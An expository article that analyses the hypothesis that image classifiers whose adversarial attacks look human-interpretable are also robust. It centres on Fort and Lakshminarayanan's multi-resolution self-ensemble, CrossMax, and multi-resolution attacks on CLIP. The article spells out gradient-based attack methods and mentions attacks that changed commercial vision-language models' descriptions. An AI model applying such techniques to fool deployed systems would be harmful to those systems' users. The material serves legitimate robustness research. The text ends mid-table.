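# The Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis: do attacks that must work at every scale look meaningful to people?

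## What the hypothesis says and the terms it uses

The interpretability-robustness hypothesis is a conjecture about image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "pear" or "apple". An attacker can fool almost any classifier by changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, so that a photograph of a pear is labelled "apple". When magnified until it is visible, the change usually looks like noise and nothing like an apple. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, described a classifier for which attacks look quite different. It processes each image at several resolutions at once and combines the predictions of several of its layers. When they altered a picture of a pear to make the classifier label it "apple", the change added an edge that divided the pear into two apples.

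Two Google DeepMind researchers named and stated the hypothesis in an August 2024 paper: "A model whose adversarial attacks typically look human-interpretable will also be adversarially robust." A model is adversarially robust if an attacker cannot change its answers by making small changes to the image. An attack looks human-interpretable if people can recognise features of the original object or of the class the attacker is aiming for.

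### How an attack works

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research here uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32 with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a stack of layers and ends with one score per class. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the most probable class. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier as dividing the space of all possible images into labelled regions, and the borders between them are its decision boundary. Nearly every image lies very close to a border in some direction. Random noise rarely points in that direction, so it takes a lot of noise to change the label for most networks, and an attacker has to calculate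 the direction instead.

The calculation uses the input gradient. Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the input gradient is how fast the loss rises or falls as each of the 3,072 values changes. Researchers often plot this same gradient to show which pixels mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) noticed that attacks and explanations both used it. Raw gradients tend to look noisy, so people had invented ways to smooth them before looking at them. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that the smoothing hid the sensitivity that attackers exploit.

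The simplest attack takes one step. If x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

which moves every value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever makes the answer more wrong. This is an untargeted attack, since any wrong label will do. A targeted attack picks the wrong label in advance, say t for "apple", and steps the other way, subtracting ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t)) so that the loss for "apple" falls. Projected gradient descent, the workhorse of the field, repeats such steps many times at a smaller size and pulls the total change back inside a fixed limit whenever it strays out. All of this assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the model completely and can therefore compute its gradients.

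The fixed limit is called the perturbation budget, and it depends on how the size of a change is measured. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, so no pixel value can change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 would give an L2 norm of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget, though an L2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the field chose budgets small enough for the true label to stay the same. The pear needed a larger budget, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255 in those pictures, sixteen times the usual L-infinity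 budget.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a better attack can lower. A weak or badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

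To make the figures comparable, Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, trying each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. The first two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, without gradients.

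Standard attacks can fail even when a model is vulnerable. Sometimes the model's gradients do not point towards nearby adversarial examples, a defect known as gradient masking, so the attack misses them. Researchers address this with an adaptive attack, which they design for the particular defence under test.

Ordinary training gives no protection. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it and adds the attacked images to the training data with their correct labels. This makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10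 model on the leaderboard reaches 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted robustness without adversarial training, and the hypothesis is part of their account of why that should be possible.

### Why anyone would expect it to be true

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that the function a machine learns for classifying images is only nearly the same as the one in people's heads. People can look at a scene and recognize a dog or a pear, but nobody can write down the function that does this, so engineers try to convey it to a machine by pairing fixed arrays of pixels with labels. The learned function agrees with the human one on the training images, on new images of the same kind and under random noise. The remaining disagreements hardly ever turn up by chance, but an attacker searches for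 them deliberately.

Fort has drawn the same comparison with AI alignment in general. In his view, people also hold their values implicitly and try to convey them through examples, and a system could match those values in every routine test but diverge badly when someone searches for cases where they differ. He considers vision the easier problem, and one to solve on the way to alignment.

Given this diagnosis, the hypothesis is a natural guess. If every change that makes the machine classify a pear as an apple also makes a person do so, then a change too small to alter the person's answer should also be too small to alter the machine's.

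The word "typically" is a problem because robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. One successful noise-like perturbation within the budget makes an image count as a failure, however many meaningful perturbations surround it. Someone could find a recognisable apple in each of a thousand successful attacks on a model and still not know whether a different search would have found noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves distinguish between agreement in most cases and agreement in all cases, and they infer from their pictures only that noise-like attacks on their model are "at least much-harder-to-find". Scale is also a problem, because a picture made with a budget of 128/255 shows what lies a long way from the original image, whereas robustness in the usual sense depends on what lies within 8/255 of it. The hypothesis therefore rests on the additional assumption, which may be true, that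 the distant pictures indicate what nearby attacks look like.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Similar ideas appeared earlier. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote in 2017 that "perhaps it is hard for interpretable models to be adversarially vulnerable". *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) describes robustness as a by-product of interpretability, on the grounds that people rely on features they can identify and are not fooled by adversarial attacks.

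Most researchers, however, had observed the reverse relation. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report studies suggesting that robust networks are easier for people to understand, with internal representations closer to human intuition. *Does Interpretability of Neural Networks Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) starts from the finding that robust models tend to have more interpretable gradients, and says that whether the relationship also holds in the opposite direction "remains obscure".

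So there are at least two claims here, and the multi-scale classifier brings in another:

- The hypothesis: if a model's attacks typically look interpretable, the model is robust.
- The converse: if a model is robust, its attacks and gradients look meaningful to people.
- The all-scales claim: if an attack has to fool a model at every resolution and every layer, that requirement makes the attack interpretable.

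Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, and the 2024 paper is not careful about this. It states the hypothesis in one direction, but the caption to a set of generated images calls their interpretability "a side-effect of adversarial robustness", which is the converse. Even if the converse is true, recognisable apples in the images don't confirm robustness, because they could be recognisable for another reason.

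The table sorts models by the two properties and gives the bearing of each combination on the claims.

| | Attacks look interpretable | Attacks look like noise |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | Fits the hypothesis and the converse | Refutes the converse; refutes the all-scales claim too if the attack had to fool every scale and layer |
| Model that is not robust | Refutes the hypothesis | Fits the hypothesis and the converse; refutes the all-scales claim if the attack had to fool every scale and layer |

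Ordinary classifiers are in the bottom right cell, which is consistent with both the hypothesis and its converse. Models in the bottom left cell would count against the hypothesis. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) places an earlier defence, ME-Net, there because its gradients are interpretable but its robustness under adaptive attack is low. The paper also places the multi-scale classifier there, after attacks cut the classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%.

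A possible candidate for the top right comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. One of their networks has a robust accuracy of 43%, and people cannot recognise the resulting images for any of the ten classes. The candidate is imperfect because an image grown from noise is not an attack on a photograph within 8/255. It is also debatable whether 43% counts as robust, since it is clearly robust compared with the undefended network's 0% but middling compared with the leaderboard's 75%.

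Both properties come in degrees, although the table shows each as simply present or absent. Read literally, the phrase "will also be" in the hypothesis allows no exceptions, so one clear case in the bottom left of the table would disprove it. In their discussion section, Fort and Lakshminarayanan put it more loosely, saying that models with more interpretable adversarial examples "tend to be more robust". One or two counterexamples would not disprove a tendency, so testing it requires measuring both properties on many models.

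### What counts as interpretable

Unlike robustness, the interpretability of attacks has no agreed measure, and researchers have used various proxies. Nobody has defined how many attacks must look meaningful to say that they "typically" do.

Researchers most often judge whether an attack looks meaningful by inspecting the images themselves. Fort and Lakshminarayanan, for example, describe the white of a cloud becoming snow on a mountain, and an elephant turning green and spiky so that it passes for a dinosaur. To show that they had not picked the best cases, they printed four generated images for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder. This addresses the concern about selection, but not the concern that anyone who already knows the target is "apple" will be quick to see an apple.

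It is better to ask people who do not know the answer, as Ross and Doshi-Velez did in a small pilot study. They showed 11 people images that had fooled one of three models, withheld the original label, and asked which digit each image most plausibly showed. For handwritten digits, people chose the attacker's target 16.4% of the time when the attack was on a model trained to have small input gradients, and 2.0% when it was on an ordinary model. For photographs of house numbers, the gap was narrower, at 46.3% against 40.0%. Another laboratory could try to reproduce a measurement like this.

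Other AI models can stand in for the human judges, but this is risky because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others while leaving people unaffected. Fort and Lakshminarayanan asked GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced what eight generated images showed, and both models named the right class every time. Those images came from attacks on ordinary classifiers, in which the attacker built the perturbation from components at several resolutions, so they don't test the multi-scale classifier.

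The last stand-in, the slope of an attack's power spectrum, can be measured without a judge. In natural photographs, broad shapes carry much more of the signal than fine detail, and the power at spatial frequency f falls off roughly as 1/f², which gives a slope of about −2 on a logarithmic plot. White noise has a flat spectrum. An attack with a slope near −2 resembles a photograph in this one statistical respect. Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that their multi-resolution perturbations follow the natural pattern, but in the caption to the relevant plot they describe the same perturbations as "very white-noise-like", which contradicts the text and may be a slip. Even a slope of exactly −2 would be weak evidence that an attack looks meaningful to people, because a photograph can be scrambled until nothing in it is recognisable without changing its spectrum.

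## Why an attack on every scale and layer might have to look meaningful

The all-scales claim comes from the design of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier, which takes in each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its own layers. They write that an attacker then has to produce "consistent attacks over all layers", and that this leads to robustness and interpretability. They leave the theory of why the method works to future work, so their paper contains the parts of an argument but doesn't set it out in full.

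### Four copies of one image

The classifier makes versions of each CIFAR photograph at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, adds random noise to each, enlarges the small ones back to 32 pixels and adds more noise. Enlarging does not restore lost detail, so the coarsest copy is a blur made from sixteen patches of colour. The classifier also shifts each copy randomly by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and colour saturation. It then stacks the four copies, each with three colour channels, into a 12-channel image called the multi-resolution input.

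The noise is large compared with a typical attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give its strength as 0.1 in one passage and 0.2 in another, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The usual attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.03.

For their main experiments, they started with ResNet152, a widely used network already trained to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR. They replaced its first layer, which accepted three channels, with one that accepts 12, and its last layer with one that matches the CIFAR classes. They then trained the whole network a little further.

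To see why resolution could matter, suppose an attacker changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, adding 8/255 and subtracting 8/255 in a fine checkerboard. Every two-by-two block of pixels contains two increases and two decreases, which average to zero. If the classifier shrinks images by averaging blocks of pixels, the checkerboard vanishes from the 16-pixel copy and the coarser ones. If the attacker instead brightens a whole region by 8/255, the average of every block inside it also rises by 8/255, so the change appears at full strength in all four copies.

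Checkerboards with larger squares fall between these extremes. The table assumes that the squares line up with the blocks.

| Width of the squares | 32-pixel copy | 16-pixel copy | 8-pixel copy | 4-pixel copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | Full strength | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| 2 pixels | Full strength | Full strength | Gone | Gone |
| 4 pixels | Full strength | Full strength | Full strength | Gone |
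| 8 pixels | Full strength | Full strength | Full strength | Full strength |

Counting dimensions shows how much this could restrict the attacker. A perturbation leaves the three coarse copies unchanged whenever its values average to zero in each two-by-two block of each colour channel. That is one condition for every four numbers, so three quarters of the attacker's dimensions, 2,304 out of 3,072, affect only the finest copy. The coarsest copy has just 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers before enlargement, so an attacker who needs to change it has only those 48 to work with. Fort and Lakshminarayanan accordingly describe the multi-resolution input as reducing the dimensions effectively available to an attacker.

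Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that range from about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the retina can resolve details about one arcminute across, so even the smallest of these movements shifts the image by at least one "pixel". Larger movements carry an object between the sharp centre of vision and the edge, where resolution and colour sensitivity are lower. The classifier imitates these effects with random shifts, a range of resolutions and colour changes. The standard explanation of microsaccades is that they stop the image from fading, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that these movements also make vision more robust.

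The analogy explains why someone would try this design, but it gives little reason to believe the all-scales claim. The paper contains no experiment on eyes, and the resemblance is loose because an eye supplies a long stream of views, while the classifier receives four at once.

### A prediction from every layer

To get predictions from the inner layers as well as the last, Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to each layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a layer's activations, the numbers the layer passes on, and turns them into one score per class. If hₗ(x) stands for the activations of layer l when the network processes image x, the probe computes

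zₗ = Wₗ hₗ(x) + bₗ,

and training adjusts only the weights Wₗ and the constants bₗ. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a version that uses 54 layers of ResNet152 in this way. A network that combines the predictions of its own layers is a self-ensemble.

Polling the layers helps only if some of them still classify an image correctly when an attack fools the last layer. To test this, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a complete network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The probes on nearly all layers were almost as accurate on the attacked images as on clean ones, and accuracy collapsed only near the end. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in the very last layers. So when an attack makes the network label a dog as a car, most of the network still produces activations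 typical of a dog. A disagreement between the middle and the end of the network suggests that someone has tampered with the image, so it could be used to detect attacks.

*Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) found that the representation of an attacked image moves further from its correct class as it passes through the network, and the accumulated error disrupts the classification layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's curves show a late jump rather than this steady drift. In both cases, an attack aimed at the last layer affects the early layers much less.

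They then attacked other layers. They show results for attacks on the probes at layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53, with layers numbered from 0 to 53. Each attack reduced accuracy at its target layer to zero and mainly harmed the layers around it. Attacks on one group of layers (early, middle or late, a split they describe as rough) did not confuse the other two groups. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation.

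### How CrossMax combines the predictions

Averaging is the usual way to combine predictions, but it can let an attacker decide the outcome by fooling a single predictor. Suppose three predictors score the classes dog, cat and car. The first two give (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0), but the attacker has fooled the third into giving (0, 1, 20). The averages are about 2.3 for dog, 1.3 for cat and 6.7 for car, so car wins even though two of the three predictors favor dog.

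CrossMax first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, so every predictor's top class scores zero. This removes any advantage a predictor would gain from having higher scores for every class. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score any predictor now gives that class from all the predictors' scores for it. Finally, it takes the median score for each class and picks the class with the highest median.

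| | Original scores (dog, cat, car) | After the first subtraction | After the second subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −2, −4 |
| Predictor 2 | 3, 2, 0 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, 0, −3 |
| Predictor 3 | 0, 1, 20 | −20, −19, 0 | −20, −18, 0 |
| Median | 3, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −2, −3 |

The final scores are 0 for dog, −2 for cat and −3 for car, so CrossMax picks dog. A plain median would also have picked dog, as the bottom row shows. The example therefore shows what is wrong with the mean, but not why CrossMax needs the subtractions.

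Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten copies of ResNet18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10, combined their outputs by taking the median, and tried every arrangement of the two subtractions. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the right order. It was 4% with only the first or with neither, and 0% with only the second or with both in the reverse order.

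The worked example suggests why the order of the subtractions matters. If the second subtraction comes first, the medians for dog and cat are both −1, and dog loses the lead it should have. Doing the other subtraction afterwards doesn't restore that lead.

The example also shows how the second subtraction affects an attacker. If an attacker who wants the answer "cat" raises predictor 2's score for cat from 2 to 3, cat's final score falls from −2 to −3, because CrossMax now subtracts a higher maximum from cat's scores. If the attacker instead raises predictor 1's score for cat from 1 to 3, cat's final score rises to 0 and ties with dog. The attacker therefore has to raise the target's score in the predictors that lag behind, since raising it where it is already highest lowers the final score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the rule to a Vickrey auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest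 bid and so gains nothing by exaggerating.

An attack that follows gradients can easily fail on a surface like this, and Zhang and colleagues later found that CrossMax masks gradients. Some of the gain from 4% to 22% may therefore come from attacks failing to find perturbations that exist.

CrossMax rewards a class for scoring evenly across predictors, whether or not those scores are high. In the tie between dog and cat, none of the three predictors ranked cat first. Cat drew level because two of them placed it equally far behind their top class. In the extreme case, which real predictors never reach, all three would return exactly (4, 1, 0). The two subtractions would then reduce every score to zero, and all three classes would tie.

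The median works well when predictors are equally good, but early layers are much less accurate than later ones, even on clean images. The self-ensemble therefore uses one of the highest scores for each class instead. Zhang and colleagues report that the released code uses the third-highest. The exact choice seems to matter little, since *self ensembling resnet152*, an outside reproduction of the model, uses the second-highest and reports a difference of 1 to 2%.

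### Does the attacker have to fool every resolution?

The design suggests that an attack visible only in the finest copy will fail, because the coarse copies still show a pear. An attack on only one group of layers will fail too, because the other layers' predictions will outweigh its effect. A successful attack must therefore appear at both coarse and fine scales, and must change the simple patterns in the early layers as well as the object parts in the later ones. If this argument is right, people would recognise such a change as an apple.

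The first step requires the coarse copies to be able to block a decision, but nothing in the design gives them that power. A single network reads the entire stack, and its first layer takes weighted sums over all 12 channels, so the finest and coarsest copies contribute to the same totals. If training leaves large weights on the finest copy, a checkerboard visible only there can still change the totals enough to change the answer. The attacker also keeps all 3,072 dimensions, because the full-resolution copy is in the stack. The dimensions are effectively reduced only to the extent that the network learns to ignore fine detail.

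The stack adds almost nothing to what the network can compute. Shrinking an image, enlarging it and filtering it are all weighted sums of pixel values. Without the random changes, the new first layer therefore computes weighted sums of the original pixels, which a first layer with wider filters could also do on the original image. But the stack makes coarse information easy to use, and training with noise favors combining evidence from several copies. Both effects may strongly influence what the network learns.

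In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own training runs, multi-resolution input did not always make the network robust. When they trained it with a low learning rate, meaning small adjustments at each step, it became much more robust to the standard attacks. With higher learning rates, it could reach good accuracy on clean images without becoming robust. Robustness also peaked early in training and then declined. The input had the same 12 channels throughout, so the network's robustness must depend on what it learns to do with them.

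The multi-scale classifier at best makes attacks that change only one scale harder. A stricter design could rule them out by using a separately trained classifier for each of the four resolutions and accepting a label only when all four agreed. A perturbation that averaged to zero in every two-by-two block could then never succeed, because the three lower-resolution classifiers would receive exactly the same input as before.

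### Does the attacker have to fool every layer?

The layers do make separate predictions, so the argument has more support here. CrossMax compares classes by their third-highest normalised score across the layers. The target class therefore beats the true class only if, for some score level, at least three layers score the target at or above that level and at most two layers score the true class that high.

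In a self-ensemble of 54 layers, the attacker has to raise the target in only three, and these could be neighbours in the same group. Suppressing the true class is harder, since it has to fall below the target's level in at least 52 layers. After the two subtractions, no score can be above zero, and any class that a layer ranks first scores exactly zero there. So if three layers still rank the true class, "pear", first, the target, "apple", can only tie with it. That happens if three layers rank "apple" first, and the outcome then depends on how the program breaks ties.

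The attacker therefore has to stop almost every layer from giving the right answer, but very few layers have to give the same wrong one. The others could predict frog, truck or ship. This is a much weaker requirement than making all the layers agree, and it weakens the case that the perturbation must look meaningful. There is much less reason to expect a picture of an apple in a perturbation that turns three layers towards "apple" and disrupts the rest than in one that turns every layer towards "apple".

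Even if the rule did require every layer to agree, layer de-correlation would not show that fooling them all is nearly impossible without drawing a real apple. In the experiments behind it, each attack targeted a single layer and was not designed to fool the others. The results show that attacks on one group of layers do not carry over to another by accident, but not how hard it is to attack all the groups deliberately.

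A rough calculation suggests that it need not be very hard. For each group of layers, let the margin mᵢ be the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the target's, and let gᵢ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes the margin by about gᵢ · δ, so to close all three margins the attacker needs

gᵢ · δ = −mᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3.

If the groups are completely de-correlated, their three gradients are at right angles. The smallest solution is then the sum of the three perturbations that would each fool one group. If those perturbations are equally long, then by the Pythagorean theorem their sum is √3, or about 1.7, times as long as each one. The factor is about the same for the L-infinity norm if the gradients resemble independent noise.

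So on these assumptions, de-correlation increases the size of the perturbation an attack needs, but by less than double. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's measurements are at least compatible with this. On a ResNet152 with a probe at each layer, robust accuracy fell to zero at around 3/255, both when they used only the last layer and when they averaged the layers. With CrossMax, some robust accuracy remained at 5/255. Multiplying 3/255 by √3 gives about 5.2/255. The close match could easily be luck, because the calculation is crude and CrossMax masks gradients.

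The solution's appearance matters more for the all-scales claim. If the three separate perturbations look like noise, so does their sum, and an attacker can use that sum to satisfy all three groups of layers. Nothing in the equations makes it look like an apple. De-correlation could therefore make a model more robust without making its attacks more interpretable.

### From coarse and consistent to meaningful

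Even if both steps of the argument hold, so that a successful attack is coarse and pushes every layer towards the target, it doesn't follow that people can recognise the result.

Coarseness is the easier half of the explanation to dismiss. Painting the sixteen patches of the 4-pixel copy in random colours produces a pattern that is as coarse as this classifier can register but depicts nothing. Coarse changes may well look more organised than fine ones. A reader commenting on *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, Fort's 2024 post about the work, compared the method with an older technique for generating images from text, in which people often blacked out everything except a random rectangle while adjusting the image. The reader suggested that both methods force the use of broad patterns and so create "interesting global structure" instead of textured noise. That seems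 right, but a large smooth blotch also has global structure.

Consistency across layers is more promising, because different layers respond to different things. Visualisation research cited by Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that early layers respond to edges, and later ones to textures, patterns, parts of objects and then whole objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ask whether a picture of a car, altered so that the network classifies it as a tortoise, activates features for a shell and legs or still activates those for wheels and doors. They conclude that the original class's features persist when the attack targets the last layer. An attacker who also had to activate the features for a shell and legs might have to draw a shell and legs.

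An earlier attack counts against that. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how Sabour and colleagues took a source image and a second image from another class, then searched for a version of the source whose activations at a chosen inner layer resembled those of the second image. They limited how much each pixel could change so that the result would still look like the source. When they converted the activations back into a picture, it resembled the second image, although a person looking at the input would have seen the source. The attack dealt with one layer at a time, so it doesn't refute the all-scales claim, but it shows that an attacker can activate a network's inner features for an object without drawing the object.

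Requiring an attack to fool the early layers as well adds little constraint. A probe there can use only edges and simple patterns, and it is often wrong on clean images. Shifting the image toward a tint or texture that is more common in photographs of the target class may be enough to fool it.

The missing premise is that the layers have no mistakes in common. Each layer classifies some images as apples that people would not. Requiring every layer to agree excludes images that fool only some of them. But if all the layers share a mistake, an image can fool every one of them without looking like an apple to people.

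The layers probably share mistakes, because they belong to one network, were trained on the same photographs, and each work only with what the previous layer passes on. Even separate networks share many mistakes. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined their ten ResNet18 networks with a plain median, which an attacker can overturn only by moving the scores of about half of them, robust accuracy still fell to roughly zero at 8/255. All ten had started from the same pretrained model, which may have made the attack easier.

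Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They attacked the complete classifier within 8/255 and magnified the successful perturbations. Some were clearly interpretable, including one that turned a cat into a dog and one that turned the sea into an apple, but others did not appear to be. Fort, using a stronger version of the classifier with all 54 layers, likewise says that successful attacks within the budget "often" agree with human perception. Both sides of the dispute over the classifier's robustness therefore report exceptions or leave room for them, though these are judgements of a small number of pictures. Interpretable attacks at so small a budget are still remarkable, and the design probably makes them more common.

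If the classifier didn't require attacks to fool every resolution and every layer, the noise-like attacks may not have done so, and they may not be counterexamples to the all-scales claim. But then the classifier's recognisable attacks, such as the cat that became a dog, aren't evidence for the claim either.

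## What the pictures produced by attacks show

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis consists of pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan adjusted images until their classifier gave a chosen answer, and people could recognise the results. When they changed how the attacker searches, they also got recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers with no robustness, which is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

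### Pictures drawn with the multi-scale classifier

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a multi-resolution ResNet152 trained on CIFAR-100. They picked a target class and took 400 plain gradient steps towards it. Some runs began from test photographs, such as the pear that became two apples and a camel that became a rabbit. Others began from a grey square with every value set to 128, so nothing in the finished picture could have come from a photograph. The four pictures for each of the 100 classes all began from this grey square.

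For the photographs, they allowed changes of up to 128/255. No pixel value is more than 128 steps from 128, so this is enough to turn any photograph into a flat grey square. An attacker who can erase the pear can also draw apples in its place, which changes the correct label. Small budgets are meant to prevent that. If a search starts from grey, every possible image is within 128 steps, so the limit would rule out nothing. They also show AutoAttack, with a budget of 64/255, turning a bicycle into a snake, with parts of the frame becoming the snake's body. That budget is still eight times the usual 8/255. Within 8/255 the results are more mixed, as the magnified perturbations of Zhang and colleagues showed.

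Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the same procedure, starting from a grey square, on two other models. A standard ResNet152 produced noise. An adversarially trained model by Wang and colleagues, then the best on CIFAR-100, produced "suggestive patterns, but not real images". They then tested all three models on each picture made for the classes "apple" and "girl". All three classified the multi-scale model's apple as an apple. The standard ResNet152 classified its girl as a girl, while Wang's model classified it as a woman. Pictures made with the other two models were classified as intended only by the model that produced them.

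This cross-check is better evidence than the pictures alone because it doesn't rely on the judgment of someone who already knows the target. But it covers only two classes, and different networks can make the same mistakes.

The robustness figures for these models don't match the pictures as closely as the hypothesis would suggest. Wang's model has a robust accuracy of 42.67% on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution network scored 25% by itself, in a test on 128 images, and about 46% when they used CrossMax to combine its layers. They describe the model used for the pictures only as a multi-resolution ResNet152 and don't mention combining layers. If they used the network by itself, the more recognisable pictures came from the less robust model. The attack would also have had to fool only the last layer, so the pictures would be relevant to the all-scales claim about resolutions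 but not to the one about layers.

### Ordinary models can produce them too

Fort and Lakshminarayanan next moved the resolutions from the model to the attacker. They took ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, with no defence, and wrote the perturbation as a sum:

P = U₁P₁ + U₂P₂ + … + U₂₂₄P₂₂₄.

Here Pᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, and Uᵣ enlarges it to the full 224 × 224. P₁ is a single colour spread over the whole picture, and P₂₂₄ has a separate value for every pixel. The attacker adjusts all the components together. P₂₂₄ alone could produce any perturbation, so using the sum doesn't change which pictures are possible.

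One attack ran against seven classifiers at once for 50 steps, adding strong random noise and shifting the image by up to five pixels at each step. The resulting pictures looked like the target classes. When the target was split between "geyser" and "lakeside", the attack produced a picture of a geyser behind trees at the edge of a lake.

The method also works on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists measures how well they match. An attacker can choose a text and adjust an image to raise its match score with that text. Adjusting the image pixel by pixel produces noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the summed resolutions instead to change the face in a painting of Isaac Newton into Albert Einstein's, Queen Elizabeth's or Nikola Tesla's, while leaving most of the rest of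 the painting alone. They also report that some of their multi-resolution attacks changed how commercial vision-language models described an image.

To see what each ingredient contributed, they used CLIP to generate images from the prompt "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed", adding the ingredients one at a time.

| What the attacker used | What the picture looked like |
|---|---|
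| A single full-resolution perturbation | Noise |
| The same, with random noise | Noise with a glimpse of structure |
| The same, with random noise and shifts | Recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings |
| Noise, shifts and all resolutions from 1 to 224 | A completely interpretable image |

The buildings appeared before the extra resolutions were added, so random noise and shifts account for a good part of the effect. The comparison covers only one prompt and does not test the resolutions without the noise and shifts. Fort and Whitaker (2025) made a similar comparison in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They found that random changes and several CLIP models together began to give the picture structure, but it became coherent only with the summed resolutions. They write that neither the random changes nor the resolutions are enough alone.

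Direct Ascent Synthesis is the same attack, used to generate images. Fort and Whitaker ran 100 steps against three CLIP models, each step using 32 randomly altered copies of the image, with shifts of up to 56 pixels. Four runs for a volcanic eruption in Iceland produced four different but coherent scenes. They found that one CLIP model is enough, although some CLIP models were "particularly bad" at this for no obvious reason. Whitaker had already released *ImStack*, a software library that represents an image as a stack of layers at different resolutions. According to its documentation, changing one pixel hardly affects the image, so adjusting pixels separately is slow and often gives noisy results.

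CLIP can give a picture a high score for "volcano" because the word is written on it. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker also had to lower the score of any picture that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". People could easily read the word, but writing "volcano" across a photograph of a pear doesn't make it a photograph of a volcano.

CLIP is not robust. Fort and Whitaker cite Fort's earlier work showing that small, easily found changes to an image can make CLIP give it any label the attacker chooses. So CLIP gives high scores for the same text to both recognisable pictures and noise. Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to recognise things also contain much of the knowledge needed to draw them.

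### Why adding up resolutions changes the result

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method avoids noise so well, but a good part of the effect follows from the chain rule.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full-size image. The gradient for the component Pᵣ is then Uᵣᵀg, where Uᵣᵀ adds up the values of g over all the pixels that each coarse pixel covers. After one step of size η on every component, the image changes by

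Δx = −η Σᵣ UᵣUᵣᵀg.

If a 32-pixel image has components at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarging copies each coarse pixel into a square block, then each pixel of the coarsest component covers 8 × 8 = 64 pixels of the image. When g is the same everywhere, that coarse pixel sums 64 equal values, so it changes 64 times as much as a single full-resolution pixel would. Enlarging then applies this full change to each of the 64 pixels. The other components contribute factors of 16, 4 and 1, so the image changes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 times as much as in an ordinary pixel-by-pixel step.

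A one-pixel checkerboard in g cancels inside every block, as it did in the classifier's coarse copies, so the coarse components don't change and the factor is 1. Wider checkerboards aligned with the blocks have intermediate factors.

| Pattern in the gradient | 32-pixel part | 16-pixel part | 8-pixel part | 4-pixel part | Total factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
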